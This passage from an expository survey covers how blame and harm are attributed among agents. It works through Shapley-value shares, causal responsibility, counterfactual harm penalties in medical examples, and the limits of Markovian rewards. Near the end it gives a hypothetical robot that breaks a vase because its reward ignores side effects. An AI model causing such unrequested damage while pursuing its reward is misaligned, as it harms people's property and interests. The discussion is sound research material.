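- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every subgroup in one scenario as in another, the member's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

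H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose that the fishermen could have coordinated without effort, but that each controls only his own boat and everyone outside the coordinating group would have overfished. Only a group of at least 91 could have saved the lake. If the fishermen join the group one at a time, in any order, the 91st therefore adds all the blame and the others add none. Each fisherman is 91st in one hundredth of the possible orders, so his share of the blame is 0.01.

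That is about as small as 1/91, so the repair does not assign any individual fisherman much more blame. It does give the group a figure of 1, and the individual shares add up to that figure. A fine of 1% of the damage may still not deter a fisherman who gains more than that by overfishing. Some legal systems avoid the problem through *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Friedenberg and Halpern take this as evidence that penalties depend on more than degrees of blame.

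They also apply the method to a committee of seven. A bill needs four votes to pass, and it fails because five members vote no. Member 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100 per member. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen from about 54% to nearly 100%, a gain of 0.453, at a total cost of 700. With N = 5,000, which reproduces the published figure, the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000, or 0.390.

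| Member | Group's blame | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: voted no, and switching would have cost her 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2: the same, but switching would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3: like member 1, but thought pressure would add only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5: like member 1, but gave the others a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6: like member 1, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

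Each row of the table uses that member's own beliefs, so the shares have no meaningful total. Member 2 bears more blame than member 1 because she could have changed her vote more easily. Member 3 thought the group could achieve less, which lowers the group's blame but raises her share because it makes her own vote more important. Even member 6, who voted for the bill, bears a little blame for not putting pressure on the others.

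Some philosophers would reject the efficiency condition. David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility does not always divide among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and cannot be split into an amount from each. On this view, the fishermen's collective blame could be 1 without any fisherman having a definite share of it.

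### Two cars at a junction

The Shapley value can also divide responsibility for risks that agents run. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. They will crash unless at least one stops. The chance of failing to stop after braking is 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Neither car brakes, because both are trying to save time, and they crash.

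To divide responsibility, Mu and Najib give each group of cars a value. This is the lowest crash probability that the cars *outside* the group could have achieved while those inside it behaved as they actually did.

| Cars that behave as they did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both | – | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| neither | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

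There are two possible orders of joining. If car 1 joins first, its failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6. If it joins after car 2, the probability goes from 0.2 to 1. Averaging the increases for each car gives

car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was better able to stop. Its braking would have removed 80% of the risk, whatever car 2 did, while car 2's braking would have removed only 40%.

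The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars braked, and no one is responsible for that part. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a share of 0.

This is reasonable if the snow caused car 2's poor grip, but less so if the car's owner never replaced the tyres. If car 2 could not stop at all, its share would fall to 0 and car 1's would rise to 0.8. To hold the owner responsible, the model would have to include the earlier decision to drive on bad tyres.

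Mu and Najib, who also study agents that trade reward against their share of responsibility, prove that the method has three fairness properties. The shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, cars that contribute equally get equal shares, and a car that contributes nothing gets none. They also argue that an agent's responsibility cannot fall when the outcome is widened to include more possibilities, as long as the wider outcome is avoidable. But this seems to fail even for a single agent. Suppose a driver runs a red light and is certain to crash. Waiting would have avoided the crash but carried a 50% chance of being late. The driver's responsibility is then 1 − 0 = 1 for the crash, but only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "crashing or being late".

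### Properties that conflict

A fair division of blame can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study teams of agents that share a reward. They assign blame for the gap between what the team earned and the most it could have earned. For any group within the team, they calculate how much more the team could have earned by changing only that group's policies.

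They then list properties that a method of dividing blame might have. Besides efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that contribute nothing to the loss, the list includes:

- Validity: the total blame never exceeds the loss.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the amount it could have added.
- Performance monotonicity: if the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent never gets more blame for a policy that earns the team at least as much.

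The Shapley value lacks the last of these. For example, suppose two robots each choose route A or route B. The team earns 10 points if both take A, 2 if both take B, and nothing if they split up. Robot 2 takes B.

| | Robot 1 takes A | Robot 1 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Team earns | 0 | 2 |
| Robot 1 alone could have added | 2 | 0 |
| Robot 2 alone could have added | 10 | 0 |
| Both together could have added | 10 | 8 |
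| Robot 1's Shapley share | 1 | 4 |
| Robot 2's Shapley share | 9 | 4 |

Given what robot 2 does, the team does better if robot 1 takes B, but robot 1's share of the blame then rises from 1 to 4. If robot 1 takes A, robot 2 can fix everything alone, so most of the blame moves to robot 2. A designer who used these shares as penalties would train robot 1 to take A, the worse route for the team.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this is not just a fault of the Shapley value. No method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that contribute nothing. They compare the Shapley value with four alternatives:

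- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it alone could have added.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group more than the amount that group could have added.
- The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value, but averages what an agent adds over all groups equally, instead of over all orders of joining.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes each group in turn, splits what it could have added equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages the results over all groups.

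Only marginal contribution fully satisfies performance monotonicity. It would assign robot 1 a blame of 2 for taking A and 0 for taking B. Average participation satisfies a weaker version, and would assign robot 1 about 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B.

They tested this on a grid with dangerous squares. One agent moved a figure towards a goal, sometimes misjudging the dangers, and a supervisor could override its moves for a penalty. The supervisor planned using an estimate of how often the mover would act well. With a correct estimate, its policy was the best response to the mover, so it should have received the least blame. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, a wrong estimate could reduce its blame.

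Marginal contribution has its own weakness, which another experiment brought out. Four agents moved along a graph with an upper and a lower level, and the team earned a point at each step if at least m of them chose the lower level, and lost a point if not. All four always chose the upper level. From the definitions, the total blame as a multiple of the team's loss is:

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
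|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution assigns each of the four agents full blame for the loss if any one of them could have fixed the problem, but assigns no blame if fixing it took two or more, as in the overfishing problem. Average participation always assigns some blame, but very little when all four agents have to cooperate.

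An investigator may also have to estimate the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues add the property that an agent should never get more blame than it would if all the agents' policies were fully known. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. A cautious method guarantees this property by calculating the agent's blame under every set of policies that fits the evidence and taking the lowest figure. In the experiments, using only the best estimate of the policies typically gave an agent too much blame. The cautious method never did, but it assigned less total blame as the estimates became more uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best.

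### Single events in a sequence

So far, this section has dealt with a team's average performance. To decide who was responsible for a particular event, we also need to consider how agents react to each other and to their own earlier actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how these reactions can distort Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

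Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first, but would have used the second if he had not. Saving the victim would require changing what he did at the first chance and also stopping him from using the second. Because the death depends on the poisoning only after this one further change, his degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would be 1 if he had planned only one attempt, so an agent can halve its responsibility by having a backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by not counting changes to the agent's own other actions, which gives the assassin a degree of 1 in both cases.

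They also object to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. In their example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and he chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the assassin's choice of wine is held fixed, the victim would have lived had the bodyguard chosen the wine, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

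Their alternative starts from a but-for cause, meaning a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if all of them had been different, but not if only some had. An action in the set is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the changed course of events. Otherwise it is a background condition. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action does not belong to the set.

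To see how often this matters, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. For each of five game sizes, from four to eight cards per player, they examined 50 games that the team under study failed to win. In half of the six-card games, where the team's two players make twelve moves between them, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted at least two of those moves as parts of causes when they should have been background conditions. Correcting such errors could change the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112% in the worst cases, depending on the method. These calculations relied on searching every alternative move and on knowing all the players' policies and every chance event.

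### Being able to prevent the outcome

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the outcome. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, prove that this can give different answers from asking who caused it. In their example, the outcome is an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, and a waiter serves it to the victim. If the waiter had not served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have stopped the drink from being served but did nothing.

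| | Caused it | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no |
| The guard | no | yes |

Karimian and colleagues define a combined form of responsibility that requires both, and only the killers have it. This looks right if the waiter knew nothing about the poison. But their model assumes that every agent sees everything that happens, and a waiter who knowingly serves poison is like a soldier in Beckers's firing squad, because she helps to kill someone she could not have saved. She still has no combined responsibility under their definition.

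The guard escapes responsibility for a different reason. Karimian and colleagues do not count doing nothing as a cause. Under the but-for test, his inaction was a cause, because the attempt would have failed if he had stepped in. If stopping poisoners was his job, he seems as responsible as the bank guard who forgot to check the door.

If omissions count as causes, asking whether a group caused an outcome is much closer to asking whether it could have prevented it. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, turn a structural causal model into a game in which agents choose the values of some of the variables. They show that a group is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition exactly when it had a strategy to prevent the outcome, provided that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. The same is true of but-for causes. In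 cases of preemption, this equivalence can hold only if the game also holds fixed whatever the definition holds fixed. For example, Suzy had a strategy to save the bottle only if the game holds fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit it.

Kerkhove and colleagues use the example of a car with a distracted driver, a detector that detects an obstacle, and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals. The car stops in time. The detector and the assistant are both causes of the safe result, because switching off either would have led to a collision. The driver is not a cause, because the result would have been the same if the driver had braked too.

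Control also passes between people and software when a program decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a human reviewer. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* argues against using the Shapley value here, because agents that contribute more to a task can end up with more of the blame. It proposes basing blame instead on whether a human working alone would have made the same mistake and whether the program referred the case.

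| | Program referred the case | Program decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone would also have erred | the human reviewer | the program and whoever designed the referral rule |
| A human alone would have got it right | the program and whoever designed the referral rule | the program and whoever designed the referral rule |

Neither entry in the top row fits the idea that responsibility requires being able to prevent the outcome. If the program decides a case that the human would also have got wrong, referring it to the human would not have prevented the error. The paper defends holding the program responsible on the grounds that it should always consider asking for help. This judges the program's conduct rather than the effect of its choice, like blaming a reckless driver who hits nobody. The other entry is harder to defend because it makes the reviewer responsible for errors that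 the paper describes as beyond the abilities of both the human and the program.

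## Why a reward based on outcomes cannot tell causes apart

Most methods described so far for assigning responsibility use a model of what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but an ordinary reward depends only on what happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use two medical treatments to show what such a reward misses.

Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so if the reward is 1 for a survivor and 0 for a death, both average 0.8 and training gives an agent no reason to prefer either. But according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never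 kills a patient who would have lived without it.

### Who would have lived anyway

To work out how many patients each treatment harms, Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model with three hidden traits that occur independently. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment. 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Let Y₀, Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 if the patient survives with no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2. Then

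Y₀ = robust

Y₁ = robust ∨ ¬resistant

Y₂ = ¬allergic

A patient dies after treatment 1 only if they are resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. All of these patients would also have died without treatment. A patient dies after treatment 2 if they are allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. But half of the allergic patients are robust, so 10% of all patients die from treatment 2 when they would otherwise have lived.

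Another 10% are allergic but not robust. The allergic reaction kills them, but the disease would have killed them anyway, just as the supervisor would have shot the trainee assassin's victim a moment later. Richens and colleagues count no harm here because their basic definition uses a but-for comparison. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition would count treatment 2 as a cause of these deaths too, if the model had separate variables for death from the allergy and death from the disease.

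### What a trial can show

A clinical trial gives some patients treatment 2 and leaves others untreated. It reveals that 80% of the first group and 50% of the second survive, but no patient is in both groups. Let h be the share of patients who would live without the treatment and die with it. The trial fixes only the totals in this table:

| | Lives with treatment | Dies with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
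| Lives without treatment | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
| Dies without treatment | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if none of the allergic patients are robust, and 0.2 if all of them are. A larger trial would measure the totals more precisely but would not narrow this range.

Treatment 1 has the same table. We know that its h is 0 and that treatment 2's is 0.1 only from the story's description of how the treatments work.

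### Harm, benefit and the harm penalty

Richens and colleagues start from a standard philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the person's utility, x the context (the patient's medical history, for example) and y the actual outcome. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

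where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default might have produced. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there was a 0.5 chance that they were robust, so the harm is 0.5. If a patient dies after treatment 1, or survives either treatment, the harm is 0. Averaging over all patients gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

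The expected gain over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, which gives the *harm-penalised utility*:

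V = U − λh

The number λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Treatment 1 is now worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1. If only treatment 2 were available, an agent with λ above 3 would leave patients untreated, because 0.8 − 0.1λ would then be less than 0.5.

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because it counts the market's fluctuations against its action. It rescales the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. An assistant that penalises harm, measured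 against leaving the investment alone, makes the clever trade if the weight on the penalty, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

### The theorem on factual objectives

An ordinary reward can match the harm penalty in one population but not in another. Subtracting an extra 0.5λ for each death after treatment 2 lowers the average reward by 0.2 × 0.5λ = 0.1λ, the same as the harm penalty. If the agent then moves to a population in which no allergic patient is robust, treatment 2 still saves 80% but no longer harms anyone by this definition. The ordinary reward still wrongly subtracts 0.1λ on average.

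Richens and colleagues prove that every substitute of this kind fails in some cases. They call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of a function J(a, x, y) of the action, the context and the actual outcome. Ordinary rewards, including those learned from human feedback, are factual. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

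The theorem assumes that, in some context, the person's utility depends enough on the outcome. For the default action and two others, the person must prefer the best outcome of each to the worst outcome of either of the others. Patients meet this condition if they would rather survive with any of the treatments than die with another. If the condition holds, then for every factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can mean taking a strictly harmful action.

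The proof constructs environments in which the harm differs but every observable frequency is the same. Suppose drugs A and B each kill the 20% of patients who are allergic to them, and the other 80% survive. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they would survive untreated. Allergy to B is unrelated to robustness. In one environment only robust patients are allergic to A, and in the other only non-robust patients are.

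| | Survival in both worlds | Harm in world 1 | Harm in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drug B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Drug A is strictly harmful in world 1, and drug B is strictly harmful in world 2. But each drug produces each outcome equally often in both worlds, so its average J is the same in both. An objective that favours A is therefore wrong in world 1, one that favours B is wrong in world 2, and an indifferent one permits the wrong choice in either. Retraining the agent after the change does not help, because the new data look the same as the old.

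The theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. The proof also assumes that the agent can take only certain actions, here giving one of the two drugs. If the agent could also leave patients untreated, half the patients would die under an objective that always favoured doing so. That objective would still never be strictly harmful, because leaving patients untreated is the default, which causes no harm by definition. An agent that maximises the patient's own utility can take a strictly harmful action only when a safer action has exactly the same expected utility, because any other safer action would have a lower one.

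By contrast, maximising the harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful in any environment. But this requires the correct causal model, and an agent that learned its model from trials alone could not tell world 1 from world 2 either. For such cases, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. This guarantees that the agent never exceeds the chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but makes it very cautious. The largest possible harm is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so both receive the same penalty, and an agent with λ above 1.5 would refuse to give either.

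### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues also applied the harm penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used an existing statistical model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default action was a dose of zero.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, slightly more improvement came with much more harm. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the improvement halved the expected harm, and losing 2% cut it by 90%.

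In absolute terms, though, the harm was tiny. The published parameters imply that at 19.3 mg the average improvement is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, while the expected harm is about 0.005 points. About 1 patient in 230 would do worse than with no drug. Because the expected harm is so small, λ had to be very large to change the dose noticeably. The harm figures also depend on how the model links a patient's improvement at one dose to the same patient's improvement at zero, and the trials could not check that link.

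### Decisions that rest on unobservable facts

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". They defend traditional decision theory, in which a doctor predicts how patients similar to their own will fare with each treatment and picks the treatment with the better expected result. In this approach, it does not matter whether the doctor's patient would have survived the other treatment, which nobody could observe.

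In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on deaths, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Suppose it also relieves pain. Mueller and Pearl argue that everyone would accept the drug if it did nothing else, but that people in little pain would avoid it if it killed 10%. The traditional approach compares only a patient's chance of dying with and without the drug, which is 10% either way in both cases. Under that approach, the pain relief is therefore a sufficient reason to take the drug.

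Mueller and Pearl also show that data can sometimes reveal counterfactuals. In their main example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% without it. A survey then finds that when men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug, and 70% of all men survive. We can work out the harm as follows:

1. Only 21% of men would survive without the drug, but 70% survive when they choose. So at least 49% of men survive because they took it.
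2. If every man took the drug, 49% would survive. So these survivors are all men who would have died without it.
3. The 21% who would have survived without the drug must therefore die with it.

The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The trial results for women are almost the same, but only 27% of the women who choose the drug survive. The same kind of reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

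In reply, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the survey measures whether the patient wants the drug, which a doctor could simply ask. The data imply that every man who would choose the drug dies without it, and every man who would avoid it dies if he takes it. Comparing average results within these two groups reveals the danger and tells the doctor whom to treat, without any counterfactuals about individuals. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with trial and survey data like these, the two approaches always detect harm in the same cases. They add that such data give an exact figure for counterfactual harm only in unusual cases, when some outcomes are certain.

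In the original example of two treatments, nobody has measured a trait that separates the patients. A condition reviewed by Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, shows why a trial then cannot guide a harm-averse agent. Divide patients into four groups and consider how much the agent's objective gains if it treats a patient from each:

| Patient | Gain from treating |
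|---|---|
| would live only without treatment | −1 − λ |
| would live only with treatment | 1 |
| would live either way | 0 |
| would die either way | 0 |

Trial results are enough to calculate the average gain if the first two numbers have the same sum as the last two. Here the sums are −λ and 0, so they are equal only when λ = 0. If the agent gives harm any extra weight, it needs information from outside the trial, unless the trial results happen to determine the size of every group.

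Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether counterfactual harm is what doctors mean by "do no harm". Under their alternative definition, a treatment is harmful if it lowers the expected utility of patients with the same known features. Treatment 2 is then harmless, because it raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%. They note that a doctor can take due care in giving a treatment that trials show works as well as the usual one, even if it kills some patients who would otherwise have lived.

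A penalty for counterfactual harm can also increase deaths. Suppose a third treatment saves 90% of patients and kills the 10% who are allergic to it, half of whom are robust. Its expected harm is 0.05, so with λ = 3 its value is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, less than the 0.8 for treatment 1. The agent therefore chooses treatment 1. In every 100 patients, this avoids killing 5 who would have lived without treatment, but 10 more die overall.

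### Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) make this point with a choice between two revolvers that each hold one bullet, one with six chambers and one with seven. Anyone forced to play should choose the one with seven. But suppose a life saved by choosing the six-chamber gun counts as 1 and a life saved by choosing the seven-chamber gun counts as ½. If the two guns' results are independent, the six-chamber gun has a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of saving a life that the other would have taken. The seven-chamber gun has a 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42 chance of doing so, which counts for only 3/42. The rule therefore favors the more dangerous gun.

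Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. Suppose a judge can either release people before trial or impose cash bail, and 5/6 avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 people, bail prevents the rearrest of 6 but causes the rearrest of 5 others who would have avoided it if released. A judge might reasonably care more about the harm the state causes than about the harm it prevents.

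Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they range over everything that would have happened under each option. The preferences can break the axioms if they range only over what actually happens, which is why critics call them incoherent. But this result does not help anyone learn the missing counterfactuals. Koch and Imai had earlier proved that data on each option separately are enough only for *additive* utilities, which score each option's outcome separately and add the scores. A harm penalty is not additive, because it depends on the combination of living without treatment and dying with it.

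Part of the dispute is whether the counterfactuals have definite answers. Mueller and Pearl assume that a full description of a patient, including unknown characteristics, determines how the patient will respond. Dawid considers universal determinism unwarranted, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps Pearl's framework but allows for chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest replacing each definite outcome with a probability before calculating utilities. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this, and that it removes the special weight on harm that the approach was meant to capture.

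The answer affects how the two treatments compare. If living with treatment and living without it were independent chance events, both treatments would have an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has a lower expected harm only if there is a fact about which patients it leaves unaffected.

### Harm as actual causation

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using actual causation and a *default utility*, a level of well-being the person can expect. Roughly, an act harms someone if the outcome falls below this level and choosing the act over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

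Richens and colleagues' definition of harm is meant to handle preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, which Eve would have stolen a moment later. Under a but-for comparison, Alice does no harm, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Their definition can still count the theft as harm because it uses a *path-specific* comparison, which removes Alice's theft but keeps fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing.

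However, the modeller has to decide when to use this comparison. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. Richens and colleagues judge that Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second. Yet the two stories have the same equations and the same ranking of outcomes, so no formula based only on the equations and utilities could give both answers. Richens and colleagues get both by using the path-specific comparison for the theft and the ordinary one for the shooting.

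They argue that the definition based on actual causation finds harm where there is none. Suppose a soldier is drowning, an officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him, because if he had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But the definition still counts the officer's choice as a cause of the death, and therefore as a harm, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire.

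The definition also compares an act with every alternative. Of all patients, 16% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8) would die after treatment 1 but live with treatment 2, because they are resistant to the first treatment, not robust and not allergic. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and 80% of those would have lived with treatment 1, which is also 16% of all patients. The two treatments therefore tie if we measure harm against the best alternative for each patient. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their account to degrees of harm and to harm spread over groups of people. Richens and colleagues reply that the account requires too much computation for most machine learning and cannot handle a continuous choice, such as the dose of a drug.

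### The default action

The definition by Richens and colleagues has its own weakness, because the amount of harm depends on the default. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she does him no harm compared with a default of giving him nothing. But if she works in a shop and he has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

The same is true in medicine. A bystander who leaves a patient untreated causes no harm if the default is to do nothing. For a doctor whose duty is to give treatment 1, the default is that treatment, and leaving the patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3, the share of patients whom treatment 1 would have saved. The modeller therefore builds judgments about duty into the choice of default.

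Changing the default can even reverse the choice between the two treatments. Suppose the default is treatment 2 because it is the standard one. Treatment 2 then has an expected harm of 0, and treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients would die with treatment 1 but live with treatment 2. Any agent with a positive λ would now choose treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They compare the choice to that of a control group in a trial, where "effective" always means effective compared with something. This is a fair defence of the definition, but the designer still has to choose a default, just as they have to choose a baseline when penalising side effects.

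### What rewards over states and actions can express

An ordinary reward cannot express some goals, even when the designer knows everything about the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) examines the widespread assumption that maximising total reward can represent any goal. It considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, it shows that some tasks have no Markovian reward, the usual kind that ignores everything before the current step. It also gives efficient methods for finding such a reward when one exists.

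A small example shows how this can happen. A robot passes junction A and then junction B, and turns left or right at each. The designer wants it to turn the same way both times and does not mind which way. If r_A and r_B are the rewards at the two junctions, the total rewards of the two acceptable routes add up to

[r_A(left) + r_B(left)] + [r_A(right) + r_B(right)]

The two unacceptable routes, left then right and right then left, have the same total reward as the two acceptable routes. So the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

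Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out exactly when such a reward exists for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve an attitude to risk, and *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. "Stay where you can still get back to the start" is a modal instruction. In a known building, a designer can list the rooms with a way back and reward a robot for staying in them, but the list becomes wrong if someone locks a door.

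Skalse and Abate also review more general results. One identifies which preferences a Markovian reward can represent if the discount for delay may vary between transitions. It does this by adding two axioms and an assumption to the standard axioms of rational choice.

Harm poses a different difficulty from the junctions. In a known environment, the harm penalty is a function of the action and outcome. It subtracts 0.5λ for each death after treatment 2 and nothing otherwise, which an ordinary reward can do. But the designer lacks the information to set the size of the penalty. Even the correct penalty is only an average, since it applies equally to the patient who would otherwise have lived and the patient who would have died anyway.

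### A richer state or a memory

An obvious response to these results is to give the reward function more information. This is enough for the robot. If the state at junction B includes which way it turned at junction A, the reward can be 1 for turning the same way and 0 otherwise.

Making the reward depend on the whole history of treatments and outcomes does not solve the problem of harm. World 1 and world 2 produce the same records with the same frequencies, however detailed those records are, so the average reward is the same in both worlds. Whether treatment harmed a patient depends on how the patient would have fared without it, and a treated patient's history does not include that.

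Adding the patient's hidden traits to the state solves the problem. If a test showed who was robust and who was allergic, the reward could penalise giving treatment 2 to patients who were both. But the penalty would hardly be needed. The agent could give treatment 2 to the 80% who are not allergic, all of whom would live, and treatment 1 to the rest, 80% of whom would live. Overall, 96% would survive, and the treatments would kill nobody. This would require only an allergy test, and an agent rewarded simply for survival would learn to use it. This supports Dawid and Senn's view that doctors should look for better predictors rather than argue about counterfactuals.

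For many harms, no such test exists. The designer then has to compute the reward from a causal model, parts of which may be impossible to check against data. Simulations are an exception, because the designer knows every random number that went into the result. The designer can rerun the episode with the same random numbers, changing only the action to the default, to see what would have happened.

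## Side-effect penalties and the choice of baseline

A designer with a simulator can rerun an episode with the agent doing nothing and compare the two runs to see what the agent changed. From about 2017 to 2021, researchers tried to turn that comparison into a general penalty for *side effects*, the changes an agent makes to the world that its task does not require. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot takes that path and breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room contains too many other things to list.

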